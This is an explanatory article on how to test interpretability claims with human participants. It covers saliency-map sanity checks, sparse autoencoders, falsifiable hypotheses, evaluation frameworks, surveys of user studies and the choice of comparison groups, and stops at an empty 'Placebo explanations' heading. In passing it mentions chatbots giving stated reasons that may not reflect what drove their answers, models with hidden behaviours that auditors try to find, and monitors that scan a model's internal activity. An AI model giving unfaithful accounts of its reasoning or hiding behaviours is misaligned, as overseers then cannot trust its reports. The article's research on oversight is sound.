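# Testing interpretability claims in falsifiable experiments with human participants

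## Which interpretability claims need a test with people

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a trained AI model produces the outputs it does. Most current models are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets through repeated correction. Nobody writes down the rules the model ends up with, and an engineer learns almost nothing by reading the parameters one by one. Researchers have therefore built interpretability methods, which take a model, and usually one input to it, and produce an explanation that a person can look at. An explanation may be a heatmap, a list of important features, a label for some internal part of the model, or a paragraph of reasons.

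Researchers who introduce such methods often add that the explanations help people such as doctors, loan officers, engineers and auditors. That is a claim about people, and an experiment with people could show it to be false. Many other claims in the field are about the model alone. Testing one kind of claim and then reporting the other causes a good deal of confusion.

### Three kinds of explanation

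A saliency map is a heatmap over an image in which the brighter pixels are supposed to have mattered more to a model's label. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of a model that labels a photo "cat". If the cat's ears light up, the natural conclusion is that the model answers "cat" because of the ears. The simplest saliency map is a gradient, E(x) = ∂S/∂x, where x is the image as a list of pixel values and S is the model's score for "cat". For each pixel, the map records how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Saliency maps are the image version of feature attribution, which scores each part of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a spreadsheet column.

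Other methods describe a part of the model instead of a single decision. One such part is a unit, a single neuron or channel that produces a number for each input. Researchers look for a short phrase that captures what the unit does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in a small language model that pushes the output towards the word "John", both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. "Adds the word John" would be a fair description, but an existing automated description, based on the texts that activate the neuron, does not contain the name.

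Some units are hard to describe in a short phrase. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual remedy has been a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a sum of a few features, each meant to be readable by itself. In symbols, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, where x is now the list of numbers at some point inside the network, each d is a direction that stands for one feature, and nearly all the strengths z are zero. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turned the 2,304 numbers in one layer of a language model into 73,728 possible features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. Cammarata doubts that this step is necessary and thinks most neurons are readable without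 it.

The most familiar kind of explanation is a reason in the model's own words. A chatbot asked which of two used cars to buy may recommend the blue one "because it has fewer miles on the clock". Anybody can read that reason, but it is more output from the same model, which may have picked the blue car because the question listed it first. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a growing worry at the AI company Anthropic that more of a model's thinking now happens outside its written reasoning.

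### Faithful is one thing, useful another

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model. Usefulness is how much better a person can do a task with the explanation than without it. An explanation can easily have one without the other.

Suppose a bank's loan model in effect refuses young applicants. Age is not an input, but hundreds of small details in the account history reveal it. A loan officer wants to predict the model's decisions so she can warn customers before they apply. A printout of the exact influence of every detail would be faithful to the model but wouldn't improve her predictions. A note saying "The model refuses people with less than five years in their job" would be false, because job length is not an input either. But young people mostly have short job histories, so the note would raise her accuracy from 60% to 85%.

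How much harm the false note does depends on the task. The officer is better off with it, at least until a fifty-year-old who has just changed employer walks in. A lawyer checking the bank for age discrimination is worse off, because the note leads him to look in the wrong place. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on who uses it and for what, whereas its faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the model.

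*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what explainability research lacks, describes faithfulness as typically necessary but rarely sufficient. In one of its examples, a refused applicant is told that the model would approve them if their age were different. This is accurate about the model but useless as advice, because the applicant can't change their age. The paper also allows that faithfulness may not be required when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. The loan officer's note suggests that this exception is somewhat wider, though perhaps not by much, because a false explanation that works will keep working only while new cases resemble the old ones.

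### Claims that can fail

An experiment can test a claim about an explanation only if someone first states the claim in a falsifiable form, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. Leavitt and Morcos start from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific statement is about reality only in so far as it is falsifiable. "The note helps officers understand the model" is not falsifiable as it stands, because its defenders can fit it to any result. A falsifiable version is "Officers with the note will correctly predict more of the model's decisions on 100 fresh applications than officers without it", which would be contradicted if officers with the note did no better than the others.

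Claims about the inside of a network also need to be falsifiable. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of the hypothesis that neurons which respond to one particular feature are "the foundation" of how networks function, which no measurement could contradict. They revise it to say that such neurons are necessary for the best accuracy, in which case switching them off should lower accuracy.

A test of the loan officers' note should assign it at random, because officers who choose to read it may be keener than those who don't. If a coin toss decides who gets the note, only chance determines how keenness, experience and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, are spread over the two groups. Chance can still produce a gap between the groups' results. The null hypothesis is the assumption that chance produced the whole gap and the note makes no difference. Researchers calculate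 how often a gap at least as large as theirs would occur if the null hypothesis were true, and they reject it if such a gap would be very rare. If they cannot reject it, the note may be useless, or its effect may be too small for that experiment to detect.

### Refuting a faithfulness claim without participants

A null hypothesis need not involve people. For a saliency map, the null hypothesis is that the map is unrelated to what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two easy ways to test this.

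In the parameter check, they computed a map for a trained network, replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same image. Random parameters contain nothing learned, so a map that reflects learning ought to change a great deal. They randomized the layers from the output downwards, in 17 steps for the photo classifier Inception v3, and also randomized single layers while leaving the rest unchanged. In the data check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can do this only by memorising, and its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing, so its maps ought to differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map over a CT scan looks the same after the network is retrained on shuffled diagnoses, the map does not explain the link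 between scans and diagnoses.

Plain gradient maps passed, and so did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its pictures are more appealing, but in the parameter check they hardly changed however much of the network the team randomized. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, also failed.

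With Integrated Gradients, another popular method, the outline of a bird remained visible through several rounds of randomization. The method multiplies a gradient by the image itself, so the image shows through whatever the gradient is. But the signs of the scores, which separate pixels that count for the label from pixels that count against it, lost all relation to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

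Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture and needs no model. Several of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. A viewer who sees the bird's outline highlighted will readily conclude that the network relied on the bird.

These results are weaker evidence about particular methods than they seemed in 2018. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the test images mostly contain one centred object, so a correct map can only highlight that object. For example, a trained network and a random one may both respond to a handwritten digit on an empty background. So they joined pairs of photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one of two groups. Guided Backpropagation passed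 the test on this task, because it highlighted the espresso for that network and both halves of the image for networks without that training.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the parameter check can favor uninformative maps over accurate ones. Maps of pure random noise do extremely well on it because each batch of noise differs from the last. An accurate map should keep some of its old shape when the top of a network is randomized, because the lower layers are unchanged and whatever they do not respond to stays irrelevant. When they blurred regions of the image and measured how well each map matched the change in the model's output, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

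Passing the check therefore proves little, and failing it counts against a method only if someone has shown that the correct map should have changed. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out more broadly that faithfulness tests measure different things, so a method can pass some and fail others. Still, Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the check, and neither critique justifies relying on visual inspection, because a map can look convincing whether or not it depends on anything the model learned. None of these studies used human participants.

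Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized parameters. Another language model then wrote a description of each feature and tried to predict, from the description alone, where in a text the feature was active. Trained and randomized models often got similar scores, especially at the larger sizes. Features from the randomized models tended to fire on only one word or a handful of words, which made them easy to describe correctly, but such descriptions reveal nothing about what the model learned in training. A measure of how widely a feature's activity spreads over different words did distinguish the two, because the spread grew in later layers of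 the trained models but not of the randomized ones.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. Autoencoders with some parts kept at or near random values scored 0.87 on the same type of description test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features but still reconstructed the data fairly well.

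A chatbot's written reason can be tested the same way. If the chatbot gives mileage as its reason for recommending one of two cars, but recommends the other when their order in the question is swapped, mileage did not decide the recommendation.

### Where the exemption ends

Claims about the model alone therefore don't need a test with participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who want explanations tested on the people who will use them, make a similar distinction. They mainly criticize methods whose authors promise utility to stakeholders, and they exempt research on model internals whose primary goal is scientific understanding. Shone and Dunlap, for example, report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and other researchers can check this by sampling more neurons.

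The exemption ends when authors claim that their method benefits people. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion piece, reports that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, and that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in a model. The detection claim is practical, but a set of labelled texts is enough to test it. The test for the auditing claim depends on who audits. If the auditor is an AI agent, comparing its success rate with and without the neurons shows whether they help that agent. Refuting a claim that human auditors will find more requires an experiment with human auditors, some with the neurons and some without.

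Claims that something is "interpretable" are harder to exempt from a test with people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and lists scientific understanding among the goals for which people need explanations. By that definition, "these neurons are interpretable" is a claim about people, even in the purest research. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a judge model given short neuron descriptions could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage as opposed to random text. This is good evidence that the descriptions carry information, but not yet evidence that a human reader could use it. The exemption is therefore best read narrowly, as covering the claim that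 a component does X but not the claim that a display lets a researcher see that it does.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept evaluation without people when earlier human experiments have validated the type of explanation, when a method is still immature, or when an experiment would be unethical. The first case still relies on results from human experiments, and an immature method will need such results later.

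More of the field's claims are likely to fall outside the exemption in future. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards work that can help safety within about 18 months. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, had described a similar shift at Google DeepMind. Some of that work never reaches a human reader. For example, an automatic monitor that scans a model's internal activity can be judged by what it catches. But Lindsey also lists "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" as a need, and whether an account is legible to the public depends on what members of the public can do after reading it.

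## Best-practice frameworks and how far research follows them

To test a claim that an explanation helps people, a researcher has to choose participants and a task. Since 2017, several groups have published advice on that choice, mostly in position papers with few experiments. They agree that researchers should test such claims, but they differ on how. Surveys of the literature suggest that most papers on explanations include no test with people.

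### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by their distance from real use. The closest is application-grounded evaluation, in which the intended users do their real work with the explanation. Loan officers, for example, would use a note about the bank's model while advising actual customers. An easier version keeps the experts but shortens or simplifies the task, so that more of them are willing to take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how well people perform when given explanations written by other people. This would show the bank whether its officers learn more about the model from an experienced colleague than from the note.

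Human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay people, and their work with a simpler task that keeps its essential features. For example, members of the public might predict the bank model's decisions about invented applicants. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level when the intended users are hard to recruit, or when the question is general, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. Participants can pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation), or work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output (counterfactual simulation). Picking the better explanation is the weakest of these tests, because people can prefer an explanation despite learning nothing about the model from it.

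Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a computed score, such as the number of rules in a model, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow researchers to skip human testing in cases such as when the type of explanation has already been validated or the method is immature. Suppose experiments have shown that people can follow short decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. A researcher may then publish a more accurate short tree without testing people again. This exemption is easy to apply too broadly, because success with a tree of 5 questions is poor evidence that people can follow a tree of 500. Doshi-Velez and Kim also don't say when a method stops being immature.

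Their general rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. An author who claims that a method helps radiologists should test it with radiologists, or at least in an experiment with a closely related task. A computed score is enough if the author claims only to have built a sparser model.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also want results at one level to inform the others. They imagine a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where the entry Mᵢⱼ records how well people do task i with method j. If a few hidden factors govern the results, such as the time available or the user's expertise, then Mᵢⱼ ≈ uᵢ · vⱼ, where uᵢ and vⱼ are short lists of numbers that describe the task and the method. Researchers could then fill in part of the table and estimate the rest, much as a film site estimates how a viewer would rate a film they haven't seen. But each measured entry requires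 an experiment on a real task, so Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest using cheaper experiments with lay people to find out which factors matter.

Research has mostly not established how results at one level relate to results at the next. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three levels and describes the step from computed correctness to human understanding as largely untested. In its experiment, 200 participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions from heatmaps of controlled correctness. Participants did worse with 70% correct heatmaps than with fully correct ones, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. They did not do detectably worse at 55% than at 70%, so on this task a method's computed correctness could improve over that range without detectably helping people.

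### Hypotheses, pictures and measurement

Leavitt and Morcos focus more on researchers' habits than on types of experiment. They argue that interpretability research relies too much on intuition and is held back by vague hypotheses, seductive pictures, unverified methods, too little measurement, and a lack of controlled experiments with human participants.

Leavitt and Morcos's most important recommendation is to state falsifiable hypotheses, preferably about causes rather than existence. Finding units in an image generator whose activity correlates with windows in its pictures would be weak evidence about how the generator works. They praise an earlier study that went further, in which researchers controlled whether windows or people appeared in the pictures by changing the activity of selected units.

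They advise researchers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels. One of their examples is the popular method of showing what a neuron does by generating the image that excites it most. For a neuron that responds to random static, this method may produce a plain gray square.

Suppose each of the d pixels in an image of static differs from mid-gray by an independent random amount xᵢ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable image is then uniform gray, so a neuron whose activity follows that probability responds most to gray. But an image's distance from gray is √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²), which is close to √d for nearly every sample. With 10,000 pixels, the typical distance is about 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Nearly all static is therefore far from the gray image that is supposed to represent it.

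To guard against this, Leavitt and Morcos recommend that authors show where an example falls among all the others, or compare it with a meaningful baseline. They also recommend that authors measure results rather than judge them by eye. An author who inspects pictures can pick the ones that support the claim, perhaps without noticing, and every unrecorded decision about what to exclude or combine is another chance to reach the result the author hoped for. The measurements can be simple. Leavitt and Morcos point out that Adebayo and colleagues reached most of their conclusions about saliency maps by randomizing networks and calculating a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance.

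Leavitt and Morcos's last recommendation, which takes up one short paragraph, is to remember that explanations are for humans and to verify that a method intended to inform people does so. They acknowledge that deep-learning researchers may feel uncomfortable with behavioural research and refer them to four earlier papers for straightforward approaches. They do not discuss who should take part, how many participants are enough, what the comparison group should see or what to measure, so a researcher could follow all their advice on hypotheses and pictures and still run an inconclusive experiment.

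### Guidelines for the experiment itself

Later authors have tried to fill this gap. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed 97 papers from the previous five years that evaluated explanations with people. They grouped the studies by what they measured, such as trust or understanding, and drew up practical guidelines for new studies. The grouping is useful mainly because it makes researchers decide what they are measuring. An explanation can raise trust in a model without improving understanding of it, so researchers who haven't chosen between the two beforehand can report whichever improved.

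Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, reviewed 607 papers with user studies and were much harsher. They concluded that most of the studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a baseline comparison, or placebo explanations, and that the participants and settings bear little resemblance to real users and applications. The missing comparisons are the most serious fault. Researchers can't tell whether an explanation helped unless they compare the results with those of a group that worked without it, and they need a placebo to check whether an improvement came only from having something extra to look at.

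Pičulin and colleagues want higher methodological standards, more recognition for good user studies in the AI community, and less reliance on purely computed scores. Recognition matters because a careful experiment with people takes time that a researcher could have spent on another method, so reviewers who value only new methods discourage such experiments.

More human studies without better standards could make matters worse. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, accept that researchers need users to judge how informative or usable an explanation is. But they argue that researchers adopted user studies before anyone had done the groundwork, and reused questionable designs from earlier papers. The resulting findings are hard to compare and may not apply outside the study.

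Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist of five questions for authors and reviewers:

- Does the paper define precisely what it wants to explain, and to whom?
- Could some experiment refute its main claim?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits its stated aim, instead of presenting a picture as proof?
- Does it describe a concrete use, as opposed to a vague one such as "helps trust"?
- Does it evaluate the explanation with people in the intended setting?

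Moshkovitz and colleagues believe that earlier work has met each of the five requirements separately, though perhaps no single paper has met them all. When a test in the real setting isn't possible, they accept a computed score only if experiments have shown that it predicts how well people do the specific task. Whether a property such as sparsity helps must therefore be tested for each use, since shorter explanations may help a nurse who has ten seconds but hinder an auditor who has a week. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow computed scores for types of explanation that have been validated, but Moshkovitz and colleagues are stricter because they require validation for the particular task.

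They also want experiments to measure whether people perform better, not whether people find an explanation plausible or satisfying. They consider this especially important for generative models, whose explanations can sound coherent without reflecting what the model did.

| Source | Main demand | When a test without people is enough | Advice on running the human experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) | Match the evaluation to the claim | Validated type of explanation, immature method, or unethical experiment | Three simplified tasks; comparison with human-written explanations |
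| Leavitt and Morcos (2020) | State hypotheses that can fail; distrust appealing pictures; measure | When the method is not intended to inform people | Almost none; four earlier papers as models |
| Rong and colleagues (2022) | Learn from earlier user studies | Outside their scope | Practical guidelines, organized around what to measure |
| Pičulin and colleagues (2025) | Raise the standard of user studies | Less often than at present | Baseline, placebo, realistic users and setting, reproducible design, stated limitations |
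| Moshkovitz and colleagues (2026) | Put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods | Research on model internals for its own sake, or a score validated for the task | Intended users and setting; performance instead of satisfaction |

Rong and colleagues and Pičulin and colleagues would give the most direct help to a researcher planning an experiment, while the other three better show why an experiment is necessary. Hullman complains in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that dozens of position papers have described what the field lacks, often in too little detail for authors to know when they have supplied it. (With Guo and Ustun, Hullman proposes a framework based on decision theory instead.) The complaint fits parts of the checklist, since two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a use is "concrete", though hardly about whether a study had a placebo group.

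### How many papers test with people

The most quoted figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers from about a decade that used terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". Only 253 of these also contained a phrase that suggested a test with people. Three team members scored each of the 253. The team set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, included some form of human evaluation.

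Other surveys have found much higher shares. According to Suh and colleagues, Nauta and colleagues' *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2023) examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five evaluated with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. In a smaller survey of explainable reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, 8 of 25 papers included user testing. Moshkovitz and colleagues put the share at 11% of 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Miller and colleagues, however, found no user testing in 23 papers from a 2017 workshop.

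The main reason for the gap is how Suh and colleagues searched. They counted a paper as a possible human test only if its title or abstract contained "human", "user" or a similar word just before a word such as "test", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "user study", a standard name for such an experiment. An abstract that mentions only a user study with 200 participants, as the one by Baer and colleagues does, therefore does not match. The search also missed every paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Nora Smith, one of the team, admits in an article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that the question of whether a paper used human evaluators "gets messy real fast", and that a single reproducible search is hard to get right.

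The figure of 0.7% is therefore closer to a lower bound than to an estimate. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) lists 220 user-study papers published by July 2022, and Pičulin and colleagues had 607 to analyse, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Even 607 would be only about 3% of 18,254, though the comparison is rough because the teams searched differently. Suh and colleagues anticipate this problem and argue that a tenfold error would still leave the share at 7%. That would be low, but not far below the 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found.

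The larger total includes papers that apply an existing tool to some other problem and don't claim to help users, because the search matched "XAI" (explainable AI) in any abstract. Suh and colleagues accept that some scientific papers need no human test and suppose that these are a small minority, but they did not count them. So the figure does not measure how often authors claim to help people and then fail to check. Their finding that 46% of the 237 relevant papers had no human evaluation doesn't measure this either, because the search selected those papers for phrases about testing and feedback, not for claims of benefit. Some of the untested methods had used human data in training or had been compared only with labels supplied by people.

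Moshkovitz and colleagues studied a narrower group, keeping only conference papers whose main stated subject was explainability. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, including whether it claims to conduct a user study with real humans. This question catches studies that an abstract leaves out, but it doesn't measure their quality. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so few checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, and the checks were spread over all 20 questions, so the 11% could be off by several points.

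The share of papers with user studies also depends on the conference. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about papers from CVPR 2025 (computer vision) and ACL 2025 (language processing), they found user studies in 19% and 20%, respectively. They note that such studies are more common still at conferences on human-computer interaction, which they did not survey. Overall, roughly one in ten to one in five papers at the main AI conferences include a test of their explanations with people. The share among all papers with "explainable AI" in the abstract is lower, probably much lower.

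There is little sign that the share of papers with user studies is rising, although the number of such studies has grown. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* counts 6 papers in 2018 and 84 in 2021. But at each of the three machine-learning conferences, the share stayed at about 9–11% in both years that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined. Over the same period, 77% of papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and about three-quarters claimed to show some practical benefit, such as finding errors in a model. Many such benefits can be shown without human participants, so negligence doesn't explain the whole gap between that last figure and 11%.

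Testing with people does not guarantee useful evidence. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and 3 gave only an approximate number. Some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students, even when the intended users were doctors or pilots. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or whether they preferred its explanation to an alternative that had grammatical errors or logical flaws. Choosing between two explanations is one of the tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, but a preference over an obviously bad alternative is not evidence that the chosen explanation helps.

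### Whether new methods should come first

Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to give new methods a lower priority until it has clearer goals and better evaluation. They do not ask for a pause, and they answer three objections to their proposal.

One objection is that the field is too young for foundations. Many current methods are broken or misleading, so researchers might do better to discard them and try new ones than to build theory around them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean a framework of goals and tests that would also apply to future methods, not necessarily theorems about existing ones. This seems right, since researchers need some test to tell which methods to discard.

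The second objection is that quick empirical work helps practitioners now, whereas foundations may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that neglecting long-term work is shortsighted, because sound principles could bring larger advances and save effort on dead ends. That is more a hope than an argument, and their own survey gives the objection some support. Of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 26 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. But as they acknowledge, satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and earlier research found that some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Also, 15 of the 34 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, which makes them poor judges of whether it helped.

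The third objection is that practical methods came before theory in deep learning, so agreement about explanations may also emerge from trying things out. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could measure progress by predictive accuracy and keep the best of many network designs, whereas explanation researchers have no comparable measure and so no agreed way to tell which method is best.

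This reply is a strong argument for better evaluation, but a weaker one for settling definitions first. Deep learning progressed quickly without an agreed theory of what a network learns, thanks to tests that anybody could run. Similarly, explanation research may most need a few well-made human tasks on which methods can fail, even while researchers disagree about what an explanation is.

Suh and colleagues address the more practical worry that participants are biased and a representative sample is hard to find. They reply that the standard datasets for testing AI models have the same faults, and researchers use them anyway. They also compare explanation methods to medicines, which no company would distribute without clinical trials, however promising the laboratory results. The comparison works well for methods already used in hospitals or banks. It is less clear that it applies to every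 paper, because drug companies drop most candidate compounds long before a clinical trial, although they also don't tell patients that those compounds work.

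## Writing a hypothesis that can fail and choosing the comparison group

A claim that an explanation helps people becomes testable once researchers write down what effect they expect, in whom, and compared with what. The comparison is easy to neglect, yet in several experiments the same explanation looked clearly successful against one comparison group and unsuccessful against another.

### One hypothesis in four versions

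Leavitt and Morcos rate their unfalsifiable claim about feature-selective neurons and "the foundation" of networks as very weak, then strengthen it three times. Feature-selective neurons respond much more to one feature, such as a curve, than to others.

The weak version is that if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. This hypothesis can fail, since a search might find none, but finding some would be little evidence that selectivity is important. A network with thousands of neurons will probably contain some that favor curves by chance, and the hypothesis doesn't include an estimate of how many. A network could also contain feature-selective neurons without using them.

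The average version predicts that switching off selective neurons will lower accuracy. This is a causal claim, and it includes the experiment that would test it. But switching off almost any neuron might lower accuracy a little. Leavitt and Morcos cite an earlier experiment suggesting that highly selective neurons matter no more than the rest.

The strong version predicts where the damage will occur and how it will vary. Switching off neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If switching off a neuron with a selectivity of 0.4 lowers that accuracy by one percentage point, switching off one with a selectivity of 0.8 should lower it by about two points, and switching off an unselective neuron should barely change it. The strong version also includes a rival hypothesis that the network represents curves through a combination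 of many neurons. In that case, erasing the combination should do more damage than switching off single neurons.

Leavitt and Morcos add that the strong version separates what is necessary from what is sufficient. That seems to claim too much, because both of its experiments remove something, and they write elsewhere in the paper that removing single neurons can't show sufficiency. Removal is also limited because a trained network has come to depend on the neuron it loses. In an earlier study they avoided this problem by penalizing neurons during training for responding mainly to one class of image, and found that the networks largely didn't need such neurons.

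### The same steps for a claim about people

The same rewriting works for claims about people. For example, a team whose model identifies birds in photos might write that "our heatmaps make the model understandable". This claim is as weak as the one about foundations because it leaves out who will understand the model and what they will be able to do as a result.

The hypothesis "People who see our heatmaps can predict the model's labels" is falsifiable but weak. If the model names 90% of common birds correctly, a good birdwatcher can predict about 90% of its labels without a heatmap, just by naming the birds herself.

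An average version of the hypothesis is "People who see our heatmaps will predict more of the model's labels than people who don't." Randomly assigning people to the two groups tests whether the heatmaps cause an improvement. But the team could still choose the people and photos afterwards, and a gain of a tenth of a point would confirm the hypothesis. The gain might also come from the heatmaps drawing attention to the bird, which an arrow would do too.

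A strong version could read as follows:

> Volunteers who check the model's labels and have no training in machine learning will study 20 labelled photos with our heatmaps. They will then predict the model's labels for 40 new photos, half of which the model gets wrong. Their predictions will be correct at least 5 percentage points more often than those of volunteers who study the same photos and labels without heatmaps, and at least 5 points more often than those of volunteers whose heatmaps highlight the bird but don't depend on the model. We will give up the claim if the 95% confidence interval for either gain lies entirely below 5 points.

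A confidence interval is roughly the range of gains that fit the data. If it runs from 1 to 4 points, the claim has failed, even though the heatmaps probably help a little. If it runs from 2 to 9 points, the experiment is inconclusive.

The population is now the people who would use the heatmaps. Half the test photos are ones the model gets wrong, so knowing birds is no longer enough. Like the combination of neurons in Leavitt and Morcos's strong version, the heatmaps that ignore the model test a rival account of why the method might work. The figure of 5 points is the hardest part to justify because it depends on how large a gain would be worth the time volunteers spend reading heatmaps, which statistics can't determine. The team should choose this figure before collecting data, ideally in a public preregistration.

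### What each comparison group rules out

Most studies compare people who get an explanation with people who get none, according to a survey by Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2018), *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems*. This comparison rules out the possibility that participants would have done just as well through practice or common sense. The comparison group may work without any AI, or it may see the AI's answer but no explanation.

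The choice of comparison group can greatly change the measured benefit of an explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people abstract visual puzzles with one panel missing. People who worked alone solved 24.6%. Four other groups saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or a list of probabilities, and solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Comparing an explanation group only with unaided people would have shown a gain of about 30 points. But the four groups that saw an AI's answer did not differ detectably from one another, although with 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

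Explanations can also help people more than the answer alone. In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also read a language model's explanation got 72.5%. With explanations written by human experts, the demanding comparison that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend, people got only 55.5% right.

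A model's confidence is another piece of output that can do an explanation's work. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier's labels were right. Every participant saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it, and most groups saw something more. The percentages of correct judgments were as follows:

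| Shown besides label and confidence | General photos | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photos | 76.1 | 57.2 |

GradCAM heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.1 points on general photos and lowered it by about a point on dog breeds. Neither difference was significant. Heatmaps looked better when Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results to match ordinary photos, leaving out images altered to fool the classifier. Automatically accepting every label above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time, people with the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with the best heatmap reached 88.8%. So about half of the eight-point gain over the AI alone came from adding a person. Without the confidence-only group, the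 whole gain would have appeared to come from the heatmap.

When researchers claim that their new explanation method improves on old ones, the right comparison is a simpler explanation. For example, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and Festor, 2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output. The usual kind names a single point, such as an income of €40,000 at which a bank would approve a loan. The new kind gives an interval, such as €40,000 to €55,000. The study compared no explanation, feature importance scores, single-point counterfactuals, and interval counterfactuals. The intervals did best, while the single points were not detectably better than no explanation. If the study had compared the intervals only with no explanation, readers might have concluded that counterfactuals help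 in general.

### Placebo explanations

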